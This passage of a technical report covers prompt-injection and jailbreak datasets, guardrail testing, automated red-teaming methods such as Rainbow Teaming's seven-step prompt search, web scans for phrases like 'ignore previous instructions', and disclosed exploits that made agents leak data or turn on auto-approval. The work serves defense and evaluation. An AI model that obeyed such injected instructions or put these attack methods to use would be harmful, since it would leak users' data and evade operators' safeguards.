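An attack family can also have a low success rate because the model fails to understand the requests. Ministral 8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests but only 24.8% after an attack had rewritten them. Some of the rewritten requests were too hard for it to follow. Reporting the success rate for plain requests beside each family's rate makes such cases visible, so readers don't mistake a weak model for a safe one.

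These success rates also don't estimate how often jailbreaks work in general. Hong and colleagues chose 50 requests that models answered readily and 50 that they answered less often. That is a sensible design for comparing methods, but a different selection would give different rates.

### Why a balanced test cannot stand for an adaptive attacker

Unlike a fixed test set, an attacker can change the mix of attack families. If someone attacking ProtectAI's detector notices that indirect injections usually get through, they can send those instead of jailbreaks. The detector would then catch 8% of their attacks, regardless of its equal-weight average.

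Attackers can also try again. Suppose a detector catches 73.6% of jailbreaks and each attempt is independent. Someone with ten attempts would get at least one past it 95% of the time (1 − 0.736¹⁰). Real attempts are less independent, since close variants tend to fail together. But an attacker who gets feedback can abandon a failing approach, and testing with a list of saved prompts doesn't measure this.

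A balanced test, with equal numbers of attacks from every known family, also can't include attacks that nobody has thought of. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens, and point out that small changes to known attacks only produce texts similar to them.

The multi-message attacks in Wang and colleagues' study suggest how much results can differ between saved prompts and prompts revised during the test. ActorAttack used 600 saved prompts, and GuardReasoner (pre) reduced its success rate from 22.7% to 14.3%. X-Teaming revised its prompts during the test, and its success rate was 91% without the guardrail and 92% with it. The comparison isn't clean, because X-Teaming was already much stronger on the undefended model. According to Fomin's summary, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defenses against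 jailbreaks and prompt injections.

Fixed tests are still good for comparing guardrails on identical inputs and for checking that an update hasn't made one worse. To support such comparisons, Waibl and colleagues left out prompts optimized against a particular model, because those prompts partly measure that model's weaknesses. Results from adaptive attackers belong in a separate row, with the number of attempts, the feedback the attackers received, and whether one success in many attempts was enough to count the attack as successful.

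### A specimen results table

Reports should also break down the false positive rate by family. A single rate would hide a problem like the one in Akhi's experiment, where the detector learned to flag harmless encoded text. Waibl and colleagues made such a breakdown possible by applying their jailbreak techniques to 100 harmless requests as well as 620 harmful ones. *Beyond AUROC* uses a complementary breakdown, testing ordinary harmless prompts separately from a set of difficult ones.

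The table below shows invented results, grouped by PIAtlas construction class, for a guardrail that protects an email assistant from indirect injections. To keep the arithmetic simple, each attack template uses only one class besides instruction manipulation, appears once, and has a harmless counterpart in the same style.

| Family | Templates | Source | Detection rate | 95% interval | False positives |
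|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation only | 300 | Four public benchmarks | 95% | 92% to 97% | 3 of 300 (1%) |
| Structural spoofing | 400 | Three public benchmarks | 93% | 90% to 95% | 8 of 400 (2%) |
| Social engineering | 200 | Public benchmark and staff | 75% | 69% to 80% | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| Scenario framing | 60 | One public benchmark | 70% | 57% to 80% | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| Obfuscation | 20 | Staff | 40% | 22% to 61% | 9 of 20 (45%) |
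| Output coercion | 0 | None | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

**Also not tested:** attacks spread over several emails, text in images, languages other than English, and attackers who can revise their attempts.

**Settings:** the guardrail's version, one threshold for all families, one attempt per template, and the date of the test.

The pooled detection rate is 87%, the equal-weight average over the five tested families is 75%, and the lowest rate for any family is 40%. The guardrail performs worse on obfuscation than its detection rate suggests, because it flagged harmless coded emails about as often as malicious ones. The first step would be to collect more templates, since there are only 20.

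## How to correct the data

Collecting more examples of a rare attack takes time, so a developer may first try to make better use of the examples already in the corpus. The easiest way is reweighting, which makes each rare example count for more in training. Fomin tried several versions of this on his 18 datasets, and none improved his detector's performance on datasets it was not trained on.

### Why reweighting failed

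In Fomin's data, indirect injections made up about half of the attacks and plain harmful requests only about 2%. He tested seven fixes, some for this imbalance and some for the detector's reliance on dataset style. The table shows how each changed accuracy on unseen datasets, in percentage points.

| Fix | Change |
|---|---|
| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Weight each sample by 1 / (size of its dataset) | −1.0 |
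| Weight each sample by 1 / √(size of its dataset) | −0.5 |
| Balance attacks against harmless text | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Penalize features that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Delete 22 features that depend on one dataset | +0.7 |

The best result came from a different model, Gemma, so it isn't directly comparable with the other six. Even a gain of 0.7 points is small compared with the 25-point drop in accuracy on one dataset when the detector had not trained on it. But these averages probably give large datasets more weight than small ones. HarmBench has only 400 of the 105,000 samples, so a big improvement there would barely change the average.

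Reweighting can't supply information that the rare examples lack. Suppose a corpus has 9,000 role-play prompts and 100 obfuscated ones, all in Morse code. If each obfuscated prompt counts 90 times, the two families have equal weight, but the detector still has no examples of any other encoding.

The result also depends heavily on those 100 prompts. Survey statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 18,000² / (9,000 + 100 × 90²), or about 396. An average estimated from the 9,100 weighted prompts is therefore about as precise as one estimated from 396 equally weighted prompts.

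Weighting also magnifies the effect of label errors. If five of the obfuscated prompts are actually harmless, they count as much as 450 mislabeled role-play prompts. In Fomin's data, weighting by 1 / size makes one HarmBench sample count as much as 37.5 samples from BIPIA, his largest dataset. Weighting by 1 / √size reduces that to about six and did less damage. Label errors or reliance on too few examples could explain the difference, but he tested neither.

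### Matching the remedy to the cause

Reweighting makes sense when a rare family already has many varied, well-labeled examples and the developer knows what mix of attacks to expect. Other causes of imbalance need other remedies:

| Remedy | When to use it | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap repeated templates | A few templates fill many records | Some real variety in the requests | Worse detection of new templates from the capped family |
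| Reweight | The examples are varied but their shares are wrong | Almost nothing | No gain on unseen datasets |
| Sample by family | Every family has plenty of records | Reliable family labels | The same few rare records in every sample |
| Collect more | A family is missing or has few templates | Staff time, prizes | New entries that copy old ones |
| Generate variants | The technique is known but examples are scarce | Computing, human checks | Reworded copies, or attacks that never work |
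| Build a new measurement | Existing tests can't tell whether the attack worked | Engineering | Scores that change with the hardware but not the attack |

Caps are the easiest way to reduce repetition. A limit of 20 records per wrapper would cut the ASB benchmark's 2,000 templates to 100 while keeping all five wrappers. Capping whole datasets is cruder. Fomin limited most of his to 10,000 samples each, which kept more than 200,000 Mosscap attempts from dominating the combined data. He did this to save computation, so it isn't evidence that caps improve accuracy. A dataset cap also doesn't remove repetition among the samples that remain.

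Sampling by family means drawing a fixed number of records from each family. If a family has 30 records and the sample needs 500 from each family, each of the 30 appears about 17 times. Repeating records this way amounts to reweighting them and has the same problems.

### Generating varied attacks

An automated search for the most harmful response can keep returning to one effective attack family, as *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, avoid this by making each prompt compete only with prompts of the same kind:

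1. Choose the features that should vary and divide them into categories. Ten types of risk and ten attack styles give a grid of 100 cells.
2. Fill the grid with simple starting prompts.
3. Pick any prompt at random, then pick a different cell to improve, favoring cells with weak prompts.
4. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit that cell, changing first the risk and then the style.
5. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to the original.
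6. Send it to the target model, and have another model compare the response with the one that the cell's current prompt produced.
7. Keep the prompt with the more unsafe response, and repeat from step 3.

A misspelled prompt therefore competes only with other misspelled prompts about the same risk, not with role-play prompts. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts worked against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The method did worse when it could only revise prompts within their own cells or when it started from scratch each time.

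*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) builds varied attacks from tactics that ordinary users have used. It used GPT-4 to find 105,438 uses of jailbreak tactics in about 16,900 harmful prompts from chat logs, and grouped them into 5,688 clusters. A language model creates each new attack by rewriting a plain harmful request with several randomly chosen tactics. Two filters then remove prompts that have drifted off topic or become harmless.

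Later methods change how the search defines variety. *RainbowPlus* (2025) and *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) both try to reduce the trade-off between variety and success, and the second trains several attacker models instead of one. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) searches over named strategies and encodings instead of wording, which makes the results easier for a defender to sort but leaves fewer possibilities to explore. *Incremental Speciation* drops the grid and groups prompts by the similarity of their text.

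A grid groups attacks only by the features its designers chose, so all 100 cells could be full without a single example of output coercion. Grouping by text can treat a new wording as a new kind of attack.

### New attacks or new wording?

A full grid can still contain mostly one attack. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity check in step 5, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the method reused its strongest prompts across many cells. Self-BLEU, a measure of how much the prompts' wording overlaps, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The check compares only wording, so two prompts that pass it may still work in the same way.

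*WildTeaming at Scale* measures how many different attacks a method finds for the same request. Two attacks count as different if a text-encoding model scores their similarity below 0.75. The middle column below averages the success rates for finding one, two, three, four and five different attacks within 30 tries. A method that found exactly one attack for every request would score 20%.

| Method, tested on Vicuna | Success at finding any attack | Average for one to five different attacks | Distinct tactics found |
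|---|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming | 93.1% | 88.1% | 55 |
| PAIR | 94.3% | 59.5% | 27 |
| AutoDAN | 89.3% | 19.4% | 36 |

The three methods look similar when judged by the usual success rate, but AutoDAN rarely found a second attack. Its prompts were almost identical to one another in wording, yet they contained more tactics than PAIR's. A developer should therefore measure variety in both wording and tactics.

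A simple check is to have someone label the generated prompts without knowing which attack family each was supposed to represent. If that person labels most of the "obfuscation" prompts as role-play, the generator has mainly produced more role-play. People should also check whether the attacks worked. In a cybersecurity test of Rainbow Teaming, an automated judge counted every prompt as a success, but human experts accepted only 80% to 94% of them.

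Abdelnabi and colleagues used the 12 attack families from their email competition to generate 500 new prompts with GPT-5.4. Ninety worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten on GPT-5.2, with no prompts revised after failing. They conclude that the families can produce new attacks, not just paraphrases of existing ones. The success rates alone can't establish that, since a paraphrase can also succeed.

### Does variety help against unseen attacks?

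Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to refuse 1,200 prompts generated by Rainbow Teaming. On 300 prompts from separate runs, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, but those prompts came from the same grid, so they didn't test an unseen family. The success rate of PAIR, a different search method, fell from 14% to zero, which is better evidence that the training generalized. When the researchers ran Rainbow Teaming again on the trained model, though, 39% of the resulting prompts worked, so the 0.3% figure greatly overstated the protection against an attacker who could keep searching.

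*WildTeaming at Scale* reports that training on either plain harmful requests or jailbreaks also improved resistance to the other. Training on both gave the strongest protection.

Obidov and colleagues provide the best evidence that variety may not matter. They retrained their attention-head add-on with one type of attack at a time:

| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected | Harmless requests wrongly refused in an over-refusal test |
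|---|---|---|
| All three types | 96.6% | 10.1% |
| Plain harmful requests only | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| GCG only | 97.2% | 11.4% |

In each of the last three rows, all the harmful examples came from one family, and the average rejection rate barely changed. The models' own safety training may explain this. Akhi's detector had no such training and missed most encoded attacks until he added 24 examples of unfamiliar types. Before paying for a varied training set, a developer should train on the common family alone and see which other attacks get through.

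### Collecting what is missing

Damianakis and Psounis recommend that injection benchmarks include several distinct templates from every construction class, with extra examples of obfuscation, scenario framing and output coercion. They also want part of each benchmark written by attackers who can adapt to a live defense.

Obfuscation was far more common in the LLMail-Inject competition than in benchmarks, which supports collecting more examples of it. Scenario framing was less common in the competition, and output coercion was only slightly more common. The better reason to collect extra examples of these two is that without enough templates, nobody can measure how well a defense handles them.

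A contest can supply the adaptive portion, but its rules determine what people submit. Abdelnabi and colleagues kept almost entirely to one goal because adding more would have left too few participants for each version of the task. They already had 64 versions across both phases, so three goals would have meant 192 versions for about 400 teams. An organizer who wants several goals could use fewer defenses or fewer email scenarios.

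LLMail-Inject awarded prizes for difficulty and for being among the first to solve a version, not for novelty. Only the second phase's blocklist required people to try something different. Microsoft's text classifier detected 60% of the first phase's attacks and 43% of the second's, but one version of TaskTracker improved from 76% to 90%. The organizers changed several defenses at once, so the blocklist's own effect is unknown.

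Encouraging novelty also reduces the number of attacks collected. The second phase, which was shorter, produced 3,688 attacks that triggered the email tool, compared with 25,323 in the first. Organizers could encourage novelty more directly by offering a prize for the first working attack in each empty or nearly empty family, with little or nothing for later variants. They could also cap the number of entries they keep from each team. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest splitting the data by team and phase, so that near-copies are less likely to appear in both the training and test sets.

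### A test for service disruption

More examples won't help if the test can't detect whether an attack worked. Iyer and colleagues describe an attack called OverThink that made reasoning models use up to 46 times as many tokens while still giving correct answers. A benchmark that checks only the answers would miss this attack.

A service-disruption test compares pairs of runs on the same model and task, one with the attack and one without. For each run, the tester records the number of tokens used, the elapsed time, the cost and whether the answer was correct. If an assistant normally uses 2,000 tokens on a task but uses 30,000 under attack, the amplification ratio is 15. At $5 per million tokens, the cost per request rises from 1 cent to 15 cents.

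The tester then sets the attacker's budget. An attacker allowed five requests a minute for an hour can send 300, which would cost the operator $45 instead of $3. The tester also has to specify the service's capacity. Iyer and colleagues cite an attack that cut throughput to 1% of capacity with only five requests a minute, but the same attack might do little to a much larger service.

They propose three types of scenario: exhausting computation, degrading the work and running up the bill. Their taxonomy also includes attacks that turn safeguards against harmless users, which deserve a separate row:

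| Scenario | Example | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausting computation | A puzzle that sends a reasoning model in circles | Ratio of tokens and time to the clean run |
| Degrading the work | Irrelevant text that causes mistakes | Drop in correct answers |
| Running up the bill | Tool calls that trigger more tool calls | Cost per session |
| Triggering safeguards | Text that makes a filter block ordinary users | Harmless requests refused |

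The test also needs legitimate tasks that use many tokens. A limit of 10,000 tokens would stop the attack in the example, but it might also cut off a user who wants a long report. The results should therefore include both how much each defense saves and how many legitimate tasks the system finishes with it in place.

### A plan for a corpus of 10,000 attacks

Suppose a developer has 10,000 attack records for training a detector, and 80% of them use role-play or other scenario framing. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity, each record has one construction class besides instruction manipulation.

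| Family | Records now | Templates now | New templates needed | Templates for testing | Templates for training | New training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario framing | 8,000 | 250 | 0 | 100 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Structural spoofing | 900 | 60 | 90 | 100 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Social engineering | 700 | 70 | 80 | 100 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Obfuscation | 300 | 20 | 130 | 100 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Output coercion | 100 | 10 | 140 | 100 | 50 | 1,000 |
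| **Total** | **10,000** | **410** | **440** | **500** | **350** | **7,000** |

The developer separates templates from requests, caps each training template at 20 records, and fills them with requests from a pool that all the families share. This reduces scenario framing from 80% of the records to 43% and raises the effective number of families from 1.5 to 3.8. Scenario framing remains the largest family because the developer expects it to remain the most common attack.

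Each family needs at least 100 test templates and 50 training templates. If the detector catches 90 of 100 test templates, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 83% to 94%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious weakness. Each family's templates should come from at least three sources, one of which the developer uses only for testing. The main work is writing and checking the 440 new templates, which would take 220 hours at half an hour each.

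The developer adds 3,000 harmless records in the same styles as the attacks, such as ordinary role-play and harmless coded messages. This brings the training set back to 10,000 records, not counting ordinary harmless text. The test set also needs harmless examples in each style.

The developer holds social engineering attacks out of the training data until everything else is settled. This family is a hard test because its attacks often read like ordinary text. If its detection rate stays flat while the others improve, the new data has helped only with the families it contains. The developer puts social engineering back into the data before training the final detector.

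Fifty training templates may be enough for encodings but too few for a subtler attack family. The developer adds more in batches of 25, retrains the detector several times after each batch, and averages the results. The developer stops adding templates for a family when two consecutive batches together produce fewer than three additional detections on its 100 test templates. The developer also pauses to investigate if the detector flags more than 2% of the harmless records in the test set, or if its detection rate for scenario framing falls by more than three percentage points.

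These decisions gradually tune the detector to the test set. The final score should come from another source that nobody has used.

### Overcorrection

Adding rare attacks can make a detector more likely to flag anything that resembles them, as happened with harmless encoded text in Akhi's experiment. To prevent this, the dataset released with *WildTeaming at Scale* includes harmless prompts that look like plain harmful requests and others that look like jailbreaks.

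A correction can also improve accuracy on one dataset while reducing it on another. When Fomin removed the directions that identified datasets, accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail-Inject but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent, another set of indirect injections. The average change was −1.75 points, so reporting only the average would hide both shifts.

Rebalancing the training data may make a detector worse at catching the common attack. Suppose 80% of real attacks use role-play, and a detector catches 95% of those but only 50% of the others. After rebalancing, it catches 88% of the role-play attacks and 70% of the others, so its overall detection rate falls from 86% to about 84%. The trade could still be worthwhile if the rarer attacks do more damage, but the developer should make that choice deliberately.

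Finally, some empty categories don't need filling. Rainbow Teaming searches for a prompt for every combination of risk and style, whether or not an attacker would use it. Abdelnabi and colleagues generated 500 prompts, and 98% of them failed against GPT-5.2. Before commissioning 130 obfuscation templates, a developer could try ten on the system they need to protect. If the model can't decode any of them, the money may be better spent on another attack family.

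## How to set defense priorities when the data are uneven

A developer with a limited budget has to decide which attacks to defend against first. The answer depends on how often each attack occurs, how often it works and how much damage it does. An attack corpus is a poor guide to all three. Evidence from outside the laboratory is more useful, but every source has gaps.

### Thirteen disclosed exploits

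The thirteen incidents Damianakis and Psounis classified were mostly simple in construction. All used instruction manipulation, as nearly every injection does, and five used structural spoofing. None needed more than three construction classes. A plain instruction was enough in four cases, not counting later variants.

Attackers usually showed their ingenuity in how they delivered the instruction. An attack on the AI browser Comet put the instruction behind a spoiler tag on Reddit, which hid it from people but not from the browser's model. CamoLeak used an invisible comment to make GitHub Copilot leak data one character at a time through image addresses. A defender who studied only the wording of these attacks would miss much of what made them work.

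Security researchers or companies reported all thirteen, so the list is better evidence of what skilled people can demonstrate than of what criminals do. It also leans toward agents connected to tools, perhaps because a stolen access token makes a more impressive disclosure than a rude chatbot reply.

### Injections on the open web

Damianakis and Psounis also cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) reported that scan in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". This produced 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. A review combining automatic grouping with manual checks left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about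 eight pages in a million.

Site operators had placed 81% of these injections on their own sites. To learn more about the goals, Khodayari and colleagues added about 3,300 injections from two search engines for internet-connected machines, which gave 15,387 in total:

| Goal | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 58% |
| Stop AI systems from reusing content | 4,093 | 27% |
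| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 20% |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

(An injection can have several goals, so the shares add up to more than 100%.)

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but some of it may be self-defense. The most common template is an instruction for the model to return random numbers, which a site owner could plausibly use to annoy companies that copy the site's content.

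The ranking of templates also depends on whether you count injections or hosts. The random-number template has the most injections, 3,504, but they are on only 373 hosts. Another template, which tells the model to repeat a fixed string indefinitely, has 1,023 injections on 1,018 hosts and would rank first by number of hosts.

Ninety-nine percent of the injections told the model to abandon its task. The search method nearly guaranteed this result, because many of the search phrases were instructions to do that. The search could easily miss an injection written in Polish, in code or as a polite note.

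Most of the injections also failed when Khodayari and colleagues tested them. They gave 13 models pages containing 100 different injected prompts, in four formats, and asked for summaries. The models obeyed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate reached 8% for small models reading plain text, which lacks the markup showing that an instruction was hidden. But none of the models had tools, so the test doesn't measure how often these injections would make an agent do something harmful. Some low rates also reflect errors rather than resistance. When the input was the complete server response, 26% of runs ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long.

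The other widely quoted web figure, a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, comes from an April 2026 post by Google. Google staff searched several Common Crawl snapshots for well-known phrases, used Gemini to sort the matches, and checked the results by hand. The post gives no counts for its malicious category, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also gives no rate per page, even though the monthly snapshots range from 2 to 3 billion pages. The trend may be real, but a defender can't use it to estimate how many attacks to expect.

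Google's description of the injections is more informative than the percentage. Attempts to steal data were few and crude, and at least one was plainly a site author's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced theft techniques that researchers published in 2025. But Common Crawl omits most social media, so both scans missed places where attackers can post text for free.

### Disclosure collections

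Public collections of vulnerability reports contain attacks that a web scan can't find, such as those typed directly into a chatbot. Mozilla's 0DIN program releases a new version of its collection every week. Thal says the few records with full attack text also include the model's response, versions of the attack adapted to particular industries, and patterns for detecting it in live traffic. These details make the records useful for building defenses, but the records are too selective for estimating how common attacks are.

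Submitters look for flaws and choose which ones to send to 0DIN. Reviewers add records to the full-text subset gradually. If reviewers approve 40 role-play attacks in one week, role-play will seem to surge even if nobody has used it more often. An analyst can avoid this mistake by comparing the weekly versions and separating new reports from newly approved ones.

These sources can give opposite impressions of how serious a threat data theft is. At least six of the thirteen disclosed exploits leaked data or credentials, compared with 13 of the 15,387 injections on the web. Both sources could be accurate, since researchers look for the worst thing an attacker could do and most website owners have no interest in stealing a visitor's files.

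### The case for the present focus

The best argument for concentrating on prompt injection, and on plain instructions in particular, is that attackers try easy attacks first. Google says that they weigh costs against benefits. An attacker whose one-line instruction works has no reason to encode it in Morse code, and a company that can't stop the plain instruction gains little from a defense against Morse-encoded ones.

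Expert opinion also supports giving injection a high priority. For its 2026 list, OWASP (2026) tested practitioners' votes against records of real incidents for the first time, and injection stayed in first place. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter, so that one unusual year of data couldn't override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. This weighting is reasonable if practitioners know about attacks that they block and never report.

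But those weights don't fully explain why injection came first. On incidents alone, it would rank eleventh at best, so averaging the ranks would give it a score of at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11), where lower is better. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes sensitive information disclosure, which placed second, as the one entry on which the vote and the incidents fully agreed, so it would score about 2 and take first place. OWASP must have combined something other than ranks, such as vote counts, or made an exception for injection.

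If strong defenses explain the low incident count, as OWASP believes, that is a better reason to maintain them than to expand them. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year to stop injections and still loses $10,000 a year to them. Cutting the program could be disastrous, but spending another $1 million could save at most $10,000 a year at the current level of attack.

Classification could also explain part of the low count. A prompt injection that makes an assistant reveal a customer list is also a disclosure of sensitive information. If the people or software sorting the incidents gave each one a single label, they may have labeled cases like this as disclosures and left out the injection that caused them.

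### The case against it

Prompt injection's place as OWASP's top risk doesn't justify concentrating on one type of injection. OWASP's entry covers both direct and indirect injections, and Invicti says the 2026 edition extends it to instructions in images and audio and to injections that persist in an agent's memory. A company that tests only 500 versions of "ignore previous instructions" leaves most of these types untested.

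Rare attacks can be the most damaging. The few web injections aimed at stealing data mostly target customer-support agents, which may have access to customer records and internal systems. Attacks that run up costs are uncommon in the research literature, but OWASP moved the broader risk of "unbounded consumption" from tenth place to sixth. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations. A few such requests might do more damage than thousands of failed jailbreaks.

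Some attacks are never recorded as attacks. A website could show an injection only to AI agents and serve a harmless page to everyone else, including Common Crawl. An operator who doesn't track spending per session may mistake an attack that runs up the bill for a busy month. If a company sets its budget by incident counts, it never pays for the measurement that would reveal these attacks.

A vote of security practitioners can underrate a problem that is common in the incident record. Invicti reports that voters put misinformation near the bottom of the list, although it ranked near the top in the incident record. This isn't evidence of a neglected attack family, because misinformation is often a model error rather than an attack.

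### A rule for choosing what to fund

The two cases are easier to compare as estimates of money saved. The expected yearly loss from an attack family is

expected loss = attempts per year × success rate × loss per success

The value of a defense is the amount by which it reduces that loss, divided by what it costs. If it works against several families, the reductions add up:

savings per dollar = Σ (expected loss from family *i* × share of that loss prevented) / cost of the defense

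The table below applies this rule to an online shop whose support agent can look up orders and issue refunds. It groups the attack families by goal, and all the numbers are invented.

| Attacker's goal | Attempts per year | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss | Defense and yearly cost | Loss prevented | Savings per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | 10,000 | 2% | $50 | $10,000 | Better filter, $5,000 | 50% | $1.00 |
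| Fraudulent refunds | 500 | 4% | $2,000 | $40,000 | Staff approval, $20,000 | 80% | $1.60 |
| Customer data | 20 | 5% | $30,000 | $30,000 | Narrower database access, $10,000 | 90% | $2.70 |
| Higher running costs | 100 | 30% | $400 | $12,000 | Spending cap per session, $2,000 | 75% | $4.50 |

Requests for forbidden content make up 94% of the attempts, but the better filter saves only as much as it costs. Fraudulent refunds cause the largest expected loss, but the spending cap is the best first purchase because it is cheap and prevents most of a moderate loss.

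Now suppose the shop sells toys and children use the chatbot, so each piece of forbidden content costs $500 in complaints and lost customers instead of $50. The expected loss from forbidden content rises to $100,000, and the filter saves $10 for every dollar spent on it, which makes it the first priority. The filter ranks above the spending cap once each piece of forbidden content costs the shop more than $225.

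The ranking can also depend on an uncertain estimate, such as how many attempts to steal customer data the shop will face. If the number could be anywhere from 5 to 80, narrower database access could save between $0.68 and $10.80 per dollar spent, making it anything from the worst to the best of the four purchases. Spending a week searching the agent's logs for such attempts may be worth more than any of the defenses.

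An attack corpus supplies almost none of these inputs. The number of attempts has to come from the company's own logs, and the loss from people who know the business. Red teaming can supply the success rate, as long as the attackers are allowed to revise their attempts. Damianakis and Psounis report early results in which a language model refined AgentDojo's injections against models including GPT-6 Sol. It succeeded at least once on a high share of tasks, and they conclude that tests with fixed injections understate the danger. The 1.6% from the web experiment would therefore be a poor estimate of a determined attacker's success rate.

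Finding no attacks doesn't mean the rate is zero. If staff inspect 10,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no attempts of a certain kind, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 in 10,000. A service with a million sessions a year could still receive about 300 attempts. Even this limit assumes that staff would recognize the attack.

The rule uses averages, so a company should give extra weight to any loss that could put it out of business. It should also repeat the calculation each time it adds a defense. Once refunds need approval, for example, fraudsters may try gift cards instead.

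### Defenses that depend less on the attack family

Estimates for individual attack families matter less if one defense works against many of those families. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP considers it most effective to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go.

Some designs enforce such limits in ordinary software. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Monday's meeting notes to Bob, whose address is in an old email. The assistant could work as follows:

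1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a fixed plan: find the notes, find Bob's address, send the notes.
2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the old email and returns only an address.
3. The software records that the address came from an untrusted source.
4. Before sending anything, the software applies a rule that the user must approve any address from an untrusted source.

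An instruction hidden in the old email can't add a step to the plan, whether the attacker writes it in Morse code, as a fake system message or as part of a story. The attacker could still substitute a false address, so the software has to track where the address came from. The defense doesn't need to recognize the attack, so the mix of attack families in a training set doesn't affect it.

The same idea applies to permissions. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that a company can't guarantee that a model won't be fooled, but it can control what the model's credentials allow. If the shop's support agent can open only the current customer's record, an attacker who takes control of the agent can't download the whole database.

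These designs leave several kinds of attack uncovered:

- **False or slanted text.** An injection that makes a summary praise a product needs no forbidden action. On the web, such attempts to promote something are over 100 times as common as attempts to steal data.
- **Jailbreaks by the user.** The person typing the request is the attacker, so separating the user's instructions from outside data doesn't help.
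- **Permitted channels.** In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the data left through an image request to an approved address.
- **Permissions the agent can change.** In an attack on GitHub Copilot, the injection made the agent turn on a setting that approved its actions automatically.
- **Excessive use of resources.** A permitted action can still be expensive if the agent repeats it 1,000 times. Cohen recommends budgets for each user and session, limits on tool calls, and automatic cutoffs.

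Fixed plans also make some tasks impossible. An agent that has to read a bug report before deciding what to do can't write its whole plan in advance. If developers let the agent revise its plan after reading the report, an attacker gets another chance to influence it.

Larry Maccherone of Lumenize raises a broader objection in the ReversingLabs article. He argues that an agent's behavior is new each time it runs, so nobody can approve it all in advance, and that restricting agents makes them worse at finding and fixing their own security flaws. He would rather invest in detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. His objection is stronger against requiring approval for every action than against narrow credentials, which don't require anyone to predict what the agent will try. Fast detection also comes too late for some losses, since a company can't take back a customer list after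 an attacker has copied it.

### Do attack corpora steer priorities?

Many studies reuse attacks from the same few benchmarks, so these collections influence how researchers test and train defenses. Researchers also use known attacks to look for new ones. Khodayari and colleagues took their search phrases from earlier papers, benchmarks, industry reports and published demonstrations, then added similar wording. Their scan mostly found familiar attacks because those were what it could detect, so using the results to argue that familiar attacks dominate the web is partly circular.

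There is less evidence that corpora influence official threat lists. OWASP based its list on votes and incident records, not on counts of attack prompts. NIST's taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, do not rank attacks. NIST sorts them by the attacker's objectives and capabilities, and ATLAS sorts them by tactic and technique. ATLAS also draws on incidents and includes case studies of at least two of the thirteen exploits.

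The categories in these lists don't closely follow the frequencies in attack corpora either. Structural spoofing appears in about three-quarters of the labeled templates from the LLMail-Inject competition. ATLAS has a category for it, but NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's entry on prompt injection don't.

Current guardrails have limits similar to those of the corpora. Damianakis and Psounis say that detectors often classify only plain English text, and PICorpus contains only text, most of it in English. Invicti says that instructions hidden in images, audio or video are a mostly undefended route. This similarity doesn't establish that the data influenced the design. Developers may have built text filters because they had text to train on, but text also takes less computation to process, and most early chatbots accepted nothing else.

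Developers' spending decisions are mostly private, so their published safety tests are the best available evidence of their priorities. In Röttger and colleagues' review of 29 model releases from mid-2024, the two most commonly reported open datasets tested for falsehoods and social bias. This is evidence against the idea that attack corpora were setting developers' priorities at the time, but it is weak because developers also ran private tests.

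Newer system cards, the safety reports that developers release with their models, could provide better evidence if they gave separate results for jailbreaks, direct injections, indirect injections and attacks on cost. Researchers could then check whether system cards start covering a new attack family soon after a benchmark for it appears, or only after a serious incident. If coverage usually followed benchmarks, that would suggest that the available data influence what developers test.
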